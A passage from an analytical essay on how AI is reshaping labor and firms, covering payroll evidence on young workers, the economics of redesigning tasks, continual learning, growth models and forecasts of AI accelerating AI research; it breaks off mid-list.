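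More importantly, a count of layoffs can't include people whom nobody hired. In translation and warehouses, much of the effect took that form.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of a wider effect comes from hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, and follow employment in each group by age.

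Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, it grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the most exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as much as in the least exposed jobs (0.89 times its November 2022 level instead of 1.10). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

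The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving. Pay has hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly helps people do the work. We would expect this pattern if AI were the cause.

The effect on total employment is small because few workers are that young. They made up 7.4 percent of the sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations has grown by 1.1 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in the least exposed.

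Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that they are describing a pattern and not estimating what AI caused. Several other things could produce it:

- Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and the companies that depend most on cheap borrowing include many that hire people for exposed jobs.
- Many employers hired too many office workers during the pandemic and then stopped.
- Exposed jobs are often ones that people can do from home, and employers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they would have to train remotely.
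- Exposed jobs tend to require more education, and the gap shrinks after adjusting for that.

Some of the gap also appeared before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the comparison excludes technology companies or adjusts for remote work. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by late 2022, so the later fall is more than the end of a boom. They also report, though, that their estimates became more sensitive to technical choices once they adjusted for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

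Other economists have reached different conclusions from similar data, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarizes several of their studies. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether employers encouraged staff to use AI, which is hard to explain if AI use was the cause. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring. Yale's Budget Lab found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment in the United States, and Johnston and Makridis found that more exposed sectors had gained jobs.

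Unemployment doesn't show an effect either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first when enough employers used AI for an effect to appear. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result. The overall unemployment rate fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

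These results can be consistent with the payroll data, since a young person who fails to get a job in an exposed occupation may take one in another and never appear as unemployed. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report a related estimate from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if employment had continued its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers name interest rates and pandemic hiring as other possible causes, and the size of the shortfall depends on a trend that might have ended even without AI.

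If AI is part of the explanation, beginners may lose out first because they rely more on what they learned in school. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models reproduce this written, standardized knowledge better than knowledge gained from experience.

Another possible reason is that senior staff already check beginners' work. If an AI drafts a document instead of a beginner, a senior accountant has no extra checking to do, so the AI can be worth using even if it is slightly worse than the beginner. If so, the gap between young and experienced workers should be widest in occupations where experienced staff already check beginners' work. Software development fits, because the gap there is large. But the gap is also large in customer service, where nobody checks most of what young workers say on calls before the customer hears it.

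## Which work resists reorganization?

Translation agencies, Alibaba and Amazon all reorganized tasks that come up thousands or millions of times a year. Redesigning a task costs money up front, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the task comes up as well as on whether AI could do it.

### The volume condition

A redesign has a fixed cost, *F*. It covers the time to study how people do the task now, write the instructions or software, connect the systems and test the result. After that, the firm saves *s* each time it does the task, after paying for the AI and the review. If the task comes up *N* times before the work changes and the firm has to start again, the redesign pays when:

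*N* × *s* > *F*

Suppose redesigning a task costs $10,000, saves $20 each time the task is done, and lasts three years. The redesign breaks even after 500 uses, or about 167 a year. A firm that processes 10,000 supplier invoices a year saves $600,000 over the three years. If the same firm argues with a shipping company over damaged goods 20 times a year, redesigning that task saves $1,200 and leaves the firm $8,800 worse off, even if AI is equally good at both tasks.

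Most firms do a few kinds of task very often and many others only occasionally. Suppose a firm has 1,000 kinds of task. The most common comes up 10,000 times a year, the next 5,000 times, the third 3,333 times, and so on, for about 75,000 tasks in all. Only the 60 most common kinds, which account for 63 percent of the tasks, come up often enough to be worth redesigning. The other 940 kinds make up the remaining 37 percent, and each is too rare to justify redesigning on its own. These numbers are invented, but any firm with a long list of rare tasks has the same problem.

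Firms can get around this by sharing the cost. A task that comes up 20 times a year in one firm comes up 20,000 times across a thousand firms, and a single provider could sell all of them the same system, as in the model by Li and colleagues. That works only if the firms do the task in much the same way. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist who looks at slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher at the dinner said this was a textbook problem and a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel thinks it would not be worth building a training pipeline for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task.

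That example is weaker than it was a few years ago, because the biologist might now show a general model some labeled slides instead of training a new one. Setup would then take a few hours of the biologist's time. But those hours add up across hundreds of small tasks, and somebody has to find out how often the model is wrong.

### The chief executive

In his 2020 essay, Ngo used the chief executive as the example of a job that developers couldn't train an AI to do directly. A chief executive sets the company's direction, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Doing any of these well requires knowing the company's industry, size, culture, and relations with competitors and governments, and how all of these might change over the next few decades. Developers can't simulate all of this the way they can simulate millions of games of Go. There are also too few real chief executives to learn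 from. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, often needed billions of steps for much simpler tasks.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he spends a third of his time, maybe 40 percent, on company culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, Fortune). Training examples for that work are hard to imagine.

Developers could gather data separately for each part of running a company. Companies keep records of whom they hired and how long those people stayed, and there are plenty of speeches. But the outcome of a hire takes years to appear and depends on much besides the decision, so a model would learn very little from each example. Ngo did not rule out that an enormous effort could succeed, but he expected AI that generalizes to be able to run a company sooner. It would learn to plan and to pick up new skills on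 tasks with plenty of data, then apply those skills to the job.

There are so few chief executives that the economy would look much the same whether AI could do every job or every job except theirs. The argument matters if ordinary jobs are partly like theirs, and Patel thinks they are. He says office workers do a hundred things a day that require judgment and knowledge of their workplace, and that these tasks vary from person to person and day to day.

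Researchers have begun to test AI on this sort of work. Wiblin (2026) describes a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. He counts the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

### Can companies collect the data instead?

In May 2025 two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, argued for the task-based approach on Patel's podcast. Douglas said that existing training methods were enough to automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data, even if nobody found better methods. Bricken added that automating this work would be worthwhile "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model." They expected the automation to happen within five years because its cost is tiny compared with the salaries.

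Patel puts the pay of the world's knowledge workers in the tens of trillions of dollars a year. At $100,000 for each kind of task, one trillion dollars would cover ten million kinds. That is small compared with those salaries, but the volume condition applies to each kind separately, so a total that looks affordable can still include millions of kinds that don't repay their cost. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many kinds of task there are and how much training on one helps with the next.

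Douglas said developers can either pay experts to break a skill into small graded steps or spend more on computing and let the model keep trying until it reaches the end result. Long tasks can be easier to score than short ones. For example, it is easy to see whether a website works and whether people use it. He also thought a model first trained on recordings of "every screen in America" could learn from tasks that are out of reach for a model trained on the internet.

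Patel objected that people instead learn their jobs by starting work, making mistakes and improving. Bricken replied that we forget how much people need to be shown, and that someone who had never opened Photoshop would want to watch a demonstration first.

Patel (2025) set out the objection more fully in an essay the following month. He described teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No set of notes would enable a student to play well on the first try. Patel thinks firms face the same problem with language models, which lose what they learn at the end of each session unless somebody writes it down. After more than a hundred hours building AI tools for the podcast, he rated them five out of ten at simple language tasks and still paid people to do the work. The human editors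 had become very good by noticing small things for themselves. Patel expected less than a quarter of white-collar jobs to disappear if AI progress stopped.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people probably learn on the job in a way that resembles reinforcement learning, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also thought most useful work was limited by something else, such as models getting confused.

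A post on the newsletter Interconnects goes further and predicts that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from learning on the job.

By February 2026 programming had become the best example for those who think AI can do without learning on the job. Amodei told Patel that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code, and that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, rarely complained that the model hadn't spent a year at the company. He said the model could read the code, and that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. Patel answered that programmers are unusual, because most of what they know about a project is already in the files.

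Firms could try to make other work more like programming by writing down what their staff know. This would be a kind of environmental control, applied to knowledge instead of floors and roads. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) points out that experts often have good answers they have never bothered to record, which could go into a document. But it also gives the example of a master chef, who may not be able to explain how they cook no matter how long they are interviewed.

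### What 2026 has added

We can't directly test the prediction that existing methods would be enough even if progress stopped, because progress didn't stop. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. But developers were also paying specialist companies to build practice environments for software such as web browsers and Excel, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the rise came from better generalization and how much from training on hand-built environments.

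*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests more directly whether agents build on earlier work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task consists of five assignments, and the later ones use information or skills from the earlier ones. In one task, an engineer compares two versions of a chip design, diagnoses a bug, fixes it, gets security approval and writes a notice to customers. The agents could keep notes between assignments, but their underlying models did not change. To pass an assignment, an agent had to satisfy every item on a checklist that averaged 27 items, with one chance to revise after feedback.

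The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. Across 17 systems, the median pass rate fell from 62.5 percent on the first assignment to 8.3 percent on the fifth.

This fall looks worse than it is, because an agent that fails one assignment doesn't get the next, which then also counts as a failure. Counting only the tasks in which it reached each assignment, Opus 5 passed the successive assignments 86, 66, 69, 85 and 70 percent of the time. So its chance of passing didn't collapse as the work went on, although the later rates cover only tasks it had handled well up to that point. The test also didn't include agents whose notes had been wiped, and we would need that comparison to measure what the agents learned. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out that an agent that improves at a familiar kind of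 work may be recalling its original training, not learning from experience.

Agents are getting better at keeping notes, but they don't always find the right one. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment in which an older model accumulated 413 files of notes, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. In another experiment, the agent had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but its software loaded only six notes before seeing each puzzle. It loaded the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when the rule would have helped.

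Douglas called it an open question whether written notes would be enough or whether developers would have to update the model itself for each user. The AI company Engram has since combined the two. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports that training a model to use a fixed set of good notes raised its accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points, after which it outperformed frontier models given the same notes. This is a company's report on its own method, but it suggests that models can gain much more from notes when they are trained to use them. If every firm needs its own training run, however, that adds a fixed cost that a small firm may not have enough work to justify.

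Workers have also resisted the collection of data on their work. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks because its models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the program. By June, staff could pause the recording for up to half an hour at a time or ask for an exemption, though Hale (2026), in *We have heard your concerns*, thought Meta was unlikely to exempt everybody. Later that month Meta decided to pause the program over security concerns (Fadilpašić 2026, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech*). Douglas had told Patel that learning on the job would be complicated more for social reasons than technical ones, and he looks right about this.

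As of August 2026, Patel still doubts, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, that AI can do whole jobs as well as people if it has to pass written notes from one session to the next. The evidence so far fits a position somewhere between the two views. Notes and long context have gone further than the saxophone comparison suggests, at least in programming, but agents still fail most multi-part professional tasks even when they can keep notes and revise. In both cases the AI still relies on generalization, because learning a job from notes and a few corrections is an example of it.

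### Other obstacles

Some work takes as long to check as to do. By the formula in the section on costs, AI saves no time on such work, however good its draft. Amodei is very confident that AI will master tasks whose results people can verify, such as programming. He is slightly less sure about tasks that are harder to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he says that skills already carry over to them from verifiable ones.

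Firms often trust a worker's record instead of checking each piece of work, as patients do with surgeons. They could do the same with AI, but only after it has done the task many times. In Lijo's example, a firm needs 352 drafts in a row without an error before it can stop checking. For a task that comes up 20 times a year, that would take more than 17 years, and by then the firm would have changed models many times.

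A firm needs a much longer record when errors are rare but serious. To be 95 percent confident that serious errors happen less than once in 100,000 cases, it needs about 300,000 cases without one. The Gradient cites a review of 31 industry predictions about self-driving cars, in which all 27 that had come due by 2023 were wrong. AI also fell short of expectations in radiology. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but job postings for them reached a record high in 2021.

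Waymo's driverless taxis show that this obstacle can be overcome, although it took millions of miles and driving that was already very good. A firm with worse AI can instead limit the harm from each error. An insurer might let AI settle claims of up to $500 and send the rest to a person. This works when the possible harm is known in advance, as it is for an insurance claim but not for a headache that might be a brain tumor.

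Legal responsibility also keeps people in some jobs. An engineer who approves a bridge can be sued or lose their license, and a language model can't. The law usually makes the engineer responsible for the calculations but doesn't require them to do every one by hand, so one engineer with AI could approve many more bridges. But proper review takes time, which would reduce that gain. Politics can be harder to work around than liability. The Gradient notes that drivers on the London Underground earned close to twice the national median, although the technology to replace at least some of their work had existed for decades.

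Smaller legal and administrative hurdles mostly cause delay. Amodei described big companies that need months to get even an easy tool like Claude Code through legal review, security checks and several layers of managers. Patel considers this an excuse, because companies hire people all the time even though hiring is slow and risky, and an AI could read all of a firm's messages in minutes. His reply is strong against the claim that AI is already as good as an employee, but weaker against the argument about cheap, subhuman AI, in which the firm has to adapt to the AI. That redesign can take years, whereas a new employee needs a desk and some training.

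Some customers want a person to do the work. The Gradient suggests that much of education consists of motivating students, that patients want emotional support as well as a diagnosis, and that superhuman chess programs didn't cause the game's revival, since people enjoy watching other people play. However, customers may want a person for only part of the service. For example, a nurse who no longer types up notes can spend longer with patients. Also, some customers who prefer a person don't get one, or wouldn't pay extra for one. Alibaba extended its AI system even though customers rated it well below the company's staff.

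Homes are the hardest places to standardize. Patel points out that people can operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, so the hardware is not the main problem. Because the robots can't learn as people do, developers have to send them into a thousand different homes to practice picking up dishes or folding laundry. Douglas thinks the problem is more a lack of data than any deep difficulty. Programmers have put an enormous amount of code online, but nobody has recorded people's movements as they go about their day.

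Households have sometimes solved this problem by moving the work out of the home or into a machine. A commercial laundry can wash sheets from many homes in one building, and a dishwasher works in kitchens with different layouts because a person brings the dishes to it. Bathing an elderly parent or finding a leak behind a wall can't be moved in either way.

Bricken described a bleak division of work in which AI does the thinking and tells people through earphones what to pick up. Part of this already exists in Amazon's warehouses, where a laser pointer shows the packer which item to take. Patel was less gloomy, because people's wages might rise if valuable AI needed their hands.

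### If AI designs the workflow

The best reply to the volume condition is that AI can now write the software and procedures that a redesign needs. Agents already tend to write programs for work that people do by hand. If AI makes redesign cheap enough, rare tasks are worth redesigning too.

In the firm with 1,000 kinds of task, cutting the fixed cost of redesign from $10,000 to $1,000 lowers the threshold at which a kind is worth redesigning from 167 repetitions a year to 17. The number of kinds worth redesigning rises from 60 to 600, and their share of all tasks rises from 63 to 93 percent. At $100, every kind is worth redesigning. Cutting the fixed cost strengthens the argument more than any other change considered in this section.

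But this depends on AI lowering the whole cost, and software is only part of it. Someone also has to find out how the staff really do the task, get access to the systems, agree on who handles the exceptions and test the result. If the software accounts for $4,000 of the $10,000 and AI makes it free, the threshold falls only to 100 a year, and the share of tasks worth redesigning rises from 63 to 69 percent. Amodei gave an example from Anthropic's customers. A company may need to rewrite an old program before it can use the new tools. The model can do the rewriting, but only after somebody notices the need and asks for it. The founders in the INSEAD experiment likewise had good tools but found more uses for them after seeing how other companies had reorganized.

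AI might take over these other parts as well. Patel thought it would be very hard for a model to take general feedback, identify its own weaknesses and build practice problems to fix them. Greenblatt thought an AI-run training process could probably already work for the podcast's own tasks, but that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product.

If AI systems can do the reorganizing themselves, they might no longer count as subhuman. AI is subhuman only at particular tasks, so a system could design a good process for insurance claims and still judge each claim less well than a clerk would. In that sense, subhuman AI could still automate work by reorganizing it. But to design a process for work it has never seen, an AI has to learn from a few examples which details matter, which exceptions are dangerous and what the customer will refuse to accept. That takes a demanding kind of generalization.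 Drexler's picture has the same difficulty, because it needs a service that can build all the others.

An AI that is bad at redesigning work might still be good enough if its designs are easy to test. If only one in ten of its designs works, then 22 designs have a 90 percent chance of including at least one that works, and the firm can find it by running them all on past cases where it knows the right answer. A firm with 10,000 old invoices can do this, but one with only 20 old shipping disputes can't tell a good design from a lucky one. Mediocre AI designers therefore help most with the frequent tasks that were already worth redesigning.

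For rare work, a firm needs a designer that can get the procedure right without much testing. When a task will come up only once, designing the procedure is most of the job. An AI that could do this design work for almost any unfamiliar task would be close to general in Ngo's sense, and firms would have much less reason to reorganize work around its weaknesses.

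## What does this imply for forecasts of transformative AI?

Many forecasters predict the year in which a machine will match people at every kind of mental work, and they expect the large economic effects to start around then. This may be reasonable if AI that can redesign unfamiliar work is already close to general. But if cheap AI that is worse than people takes over a lot of work first, those effects will start earlier than they expect.

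### Counting tasks

Other forecasters track the share of tasks that AI can do. The best-known example is a model that Tom Davidson published at Open Philanthropy in 2023. In the model, larger training runs and better algorithms let AI do more tasks, starting with the easiest. AI also speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so each advance makes the next one come sooner. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

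In Davidson's model, AI can do a task if a firm could profitably hand the task over after less than a year of engineering and workflow changes. The model therefore allows only for quick redesign, and AT&T's conversion to dial telephones would have taken too long to count. Finnveden cited the model as an example of the rival hypothesis that AI takes over one task at a time.

*GATE* (2025), a growth model from Epoch AI, also follows the spread of automation through the economy and includes bottlenecks. It uses one fixed number for how well AI can substitute for human labor, and it leaves out regulations that might reserve the work of lawyers or judges for people. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has built a simpler, eight-parameter model to forecast when AI will automate AI development.

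If AI could do a fifth of all tasks in 2027 and all of them in 2037, both kinds of forecaster would agree about 2037 but disagree about the ten years before it. If the argument about cheap AI is right, most of the reorganizing would happen in those ten years.

### Many mediocre copies or a few excellent ones

What AI does in those years depends partly on how many copies developers can run. Finnveden's claim that they can run an enormous number comes from a 2023 estimate. At the time, developers increased model size and the amount of training text together. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as generating one, so in the time it takes to train a model, the same chips can generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on.

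Finnveden supposed that a quarter of the world's AI chips, about 10²¹ operations per second, had spent a year training one model. The same chips could then produce at least 23 million tokens per second, enough to run nearly 500,000 copies at once at 50 tokens per second each.

The copies can be mediocre if quantity can make up for quality. If 100,000 people are doing AI research at any moment, the copies would match their combined output once each token was equivalent to about 1/230 of a second of a researcher's thinking.

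Greenblatt objected at the end of 2024 that developers had found another way to use computation, which was to let a model reason for much longer before it answers. This improves the answer but makes it expensive, so the first AI as good as a top expert might be scarce. Greenblatt supposed that it would cost ten times as much per hour as an expert who charges $300, and that a leading company would have $15 million worth of computing an hour about three years later. That would pay for 5,000 AI experts, which could work around the clock and so replace about 20,000 people. Earlier estimates had been in the tens or hundreds of millions.

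Finnveden replied that a model's long reasoning may still be a lot of mediocre thinking that adds up to something better. Each step can be one any competent person could have taken. Greenblatt did not expect the scarcity to last. If costs fell fiftyfold in a year, the 20,000 would become a million. Greenblatt later said the scarcity might last three months or less.

Whether expert AI or cheap, mediocre AI comes first affects where the first large effects would appear. A company with 20,000 machine experts would give them its most valuable work, which for an AI company is probably its own research. Half a million mediocre copies would be better suited to routine work such as processing invoices.

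Paid freelance work has so far followed Finnveden's order, since agents on the Remote Labor Index were cheaper than professionals before they were as good. But a few hours of an expensive model's time can be worth far more in mathematics, where a computer checks the result. Greenblatt may therefore be right about some fields and Finnveden about others.

### From tasks to output

Forecasters who count tasks have to convert the share of tasks automated into economic output. In the simple case earlier, automating half of the work at most doubled output, because every product needed its steps in fixed proportions. But people can often partly make up for a scarce task with a plentiful one. A hospital with too few nurses but unlimited free test analysis could test more people and catch illnesses before they need much nursing.

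Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Demirer, Musolff and Yang put at 0.25 for the stages of writing software. Suppose that all tasks matter equally, that a share *b* of them becomes free, and that the people who did them move to the rest. If σ is below 1, output rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − *b*))^(1/(1 − σ))

Moving the same people to fewer tasks multiplies the labor on each remaining task by 1/(1 − *b*). The unlimited supply of free tasks multiplies output by a further (1/(1 − *b*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). When tasks can't substitute for one another at all, σ is 0 and the second factor is 1, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *b*). When σ is one half, the two factors are equal and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *b*)².

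The table also includes two cases with friction. In the first, only half of the displaced people move to the remaining tasks, and the others produce nothing. In the second, everyone moves, but checking each automated task takes 27 percent as long as doing it used to, as in GDPval.

| | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does 50% of tasks, no friction | 2× | 2.7× | 4× |
| … half of the displaced people move | 1.5× | 2.0× | 3× |
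| … people check the AI's work | 1.6× | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| AI does 90% of tasks, no friction | 10× | 27× | 100× |
| … half of the displaced people move | 5.5× | 15× | 55× |
| … people check the AI's work | 2.9× | 3.0× | 3.1× |

If half the displaced people don't move, the gain at 90 percent falls by roughly half. Checking reduces the gain to about threefold at any elasticity. Even if AI did every task, output would rise only 3.7-fold, the same ceiling as in GDPval.

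A forecast of the share of tasks that AI can do is not very informative without a forecast of checking time. With 90 percent of tasks automated and no substitution, the gain rises from 2.9 to 3.3 times if AI takes over half of the remaining tasks, but to 4.5 times if checking takes half as long instead. Chaining steps under one check could therefore matter more for the economy than extending AI to the last few kinds of work.

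The formula does not predict how long any of this takes. A fourfold rise in output means growth of about 15 percent a year if it takes ten years, which would be transformative, but less than 3 percent a year if it takes fifty.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the American economy. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links" and assume a σ of 0.3. Part of their evidence is that computing has become far cheaper since 2000, yet the share of business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If firms could easily substitute computing for other inputs, they would presumably have spent a growing share on it.

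They estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If the machines had been free, the formula would give a sixfold rise in output from that change alone, or about 2.5 percent a year for 73 years. So even automation on this scale can produce ordinary growth rates if it happens slowly enough.

These shares are shaky because they come from asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was actually half as fast as in ChatGPT's data, that estimate falls to 0.1 percentage points.

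Two of their examples show how little GDP can rise when AI automates only some of the work. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. If AI did an unlimited amount of this work for free, GDP would rise by about 2 percent with a σ of 0.5. If AI did all cognitive labor, which they take to be a third of GDP, GDP would rise by a little under a fifth with a σ of 0.3. But these examples assume the displaced people stay idle. In the simple economy above, with labor as the only input, automating a third of the tasks multiplies output by 1.2 if those people stay idle and by 1.8 if they move to the remaining tasks.

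Jones and Tonetti model long-run growth when machines do research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both cases automation speeds up research, which brings more automation, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. If people keep even a few percent of the tasks permanently, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

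Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2020) review growth models and find that growth can accelerate without limit when machines do all of the production and research, but usually stays bounded when people remain essential. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weigh nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They conclude that AI able to replace human labor broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times faster, but that nobody should be very confident of this. A newer model by Davidson and colleagues, summarized in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), allows runaway growth even with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

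Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes two reasonable objections to Jones and Tonetti's model. It has ideas improve all tasks in the same general way, although inventors have the most to gain by working on the bottlenecks, and it has no AI workers that firms can add as they add machines. But AI workers would relieve a bottleneck only if they can do the bottleneck task, and it may be a bottleneck because they do it badly or because nobody can check their work quickly.

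Although weak links slow some of AI's effects, Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may speed up its risks, since breaking one link can do great damage. An AI that is far better than people at hacking but mediocre at everything else would add little to GDP, yet it could cripple a financial system. A definition of transformative AI based on growth would miss this danger.

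### Three views on timing

Forecasters also disagree about whether firms will reorganize faster than AI improves.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that better AI will still require reorganization, which is slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting those products adopted. Adoption depends on how fast people, organizations and laws change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity.

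Charles Jones, Tonetti's co-author, reaches a similar date using a weak-links argument and expects modest effects on growth for a decade or two. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) quotes his comparison with computing, in which a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

The slow view fits the small fall in call center employment and the way extra code piles up before release. It fits less well with the startups that were ahead within ten weeks of seeing how others had reorganized.

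Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that fitting existing models into a company took a lot of tedious work, but that a "drop-in remote worker" could join a firm much as a new employee does. Aschenbrenner thought such a worker might well arrive before firms had finished reorganizing around earlier models, so the economic effects would come in a jump. Aschenbrenner also thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

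Events since then support part of this. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen much faster than most firms redesign their work. But Epoch's test of the best models on its own work showed that they are not yet drop-in workers. Programmers also changed how they work without waiting for such a model, and at the company that ordered a doubling of output, they had changed much of it within a year.

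The third view is that broad automation by imperfect systems comes first. Douglas and Bricken argued a version of this in 2025, saying that existing training methods could automate white-collar work. The same year, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued that most of AI's economic value would come from replacing labor across the economy rather than from automating research. They thought AI able to do a researcher's whole job would need so many abilities that it could already do most other jobs.

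The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) criticizes Jones for assuming that automation comes late. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. But this prediction is about how fast automation comes, and it could come true even if AI takes over only the work it does better than people.

The third view holds only if firms hand over a large share of work to AI while it is still worse than people at that work. The best evidence for this comes from translation and customer service. Many other kinds of task aren't done in enough volume to justify redesigning the work, unless AI makes redesign much cheaper.

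Suppose that general AI arrives in five years, that σ is 0.3, and that AI's work needs no checking. If firms hand over 5 percent of the remaining tasks to AI each year, AI will be doing 23 percent of tasks by then, and output will be 1.4 times its current level. If they hand over 20 percent a year, those figures will be 67 percent and almost five times. At the slower pace, nearly all of the change comes from general AI acting as a drop-in worker, while at the faster pace most jobs have already changed by the time it arrives.

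### Where reorganization is fastest

AI companies can probably reorganize their research faster than other firms can reorganize their work. Their staff build the tools and know what they can do. Much of the research is coding, and the code contains most of the context needed to work on it. For many changes, tests quickly show whether they helped. The companies also don't need customers to accept the result.

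*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week METR study, conducted between August and October 2026, of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR examined internal test results, computing and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speedup, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI.

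The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which adds that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

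Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that helps double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told prospective investors on November 10, five days after METR's report, that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall pace and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It didn't say how much acceleration it expected or when.

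An outsider can't do much with a forecast whose basis is secret, but there is good reason to allow forecasts here, because benchmarks measure finished models and so show an acceleration months after it starts. An earlier version of the filing warned that Anthropic might recognize an acceleration only afterward, and the company then added that this had already happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that July's models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, lean toward thinking they hadn't.

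#### How much of the work is AI doing?

A doubling of progress implies that AI is speeding up researchers by much more than twice. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains this in steps:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. If it used to contribute between half as much as algorithms and the same amount, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because it is uncertain how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused.
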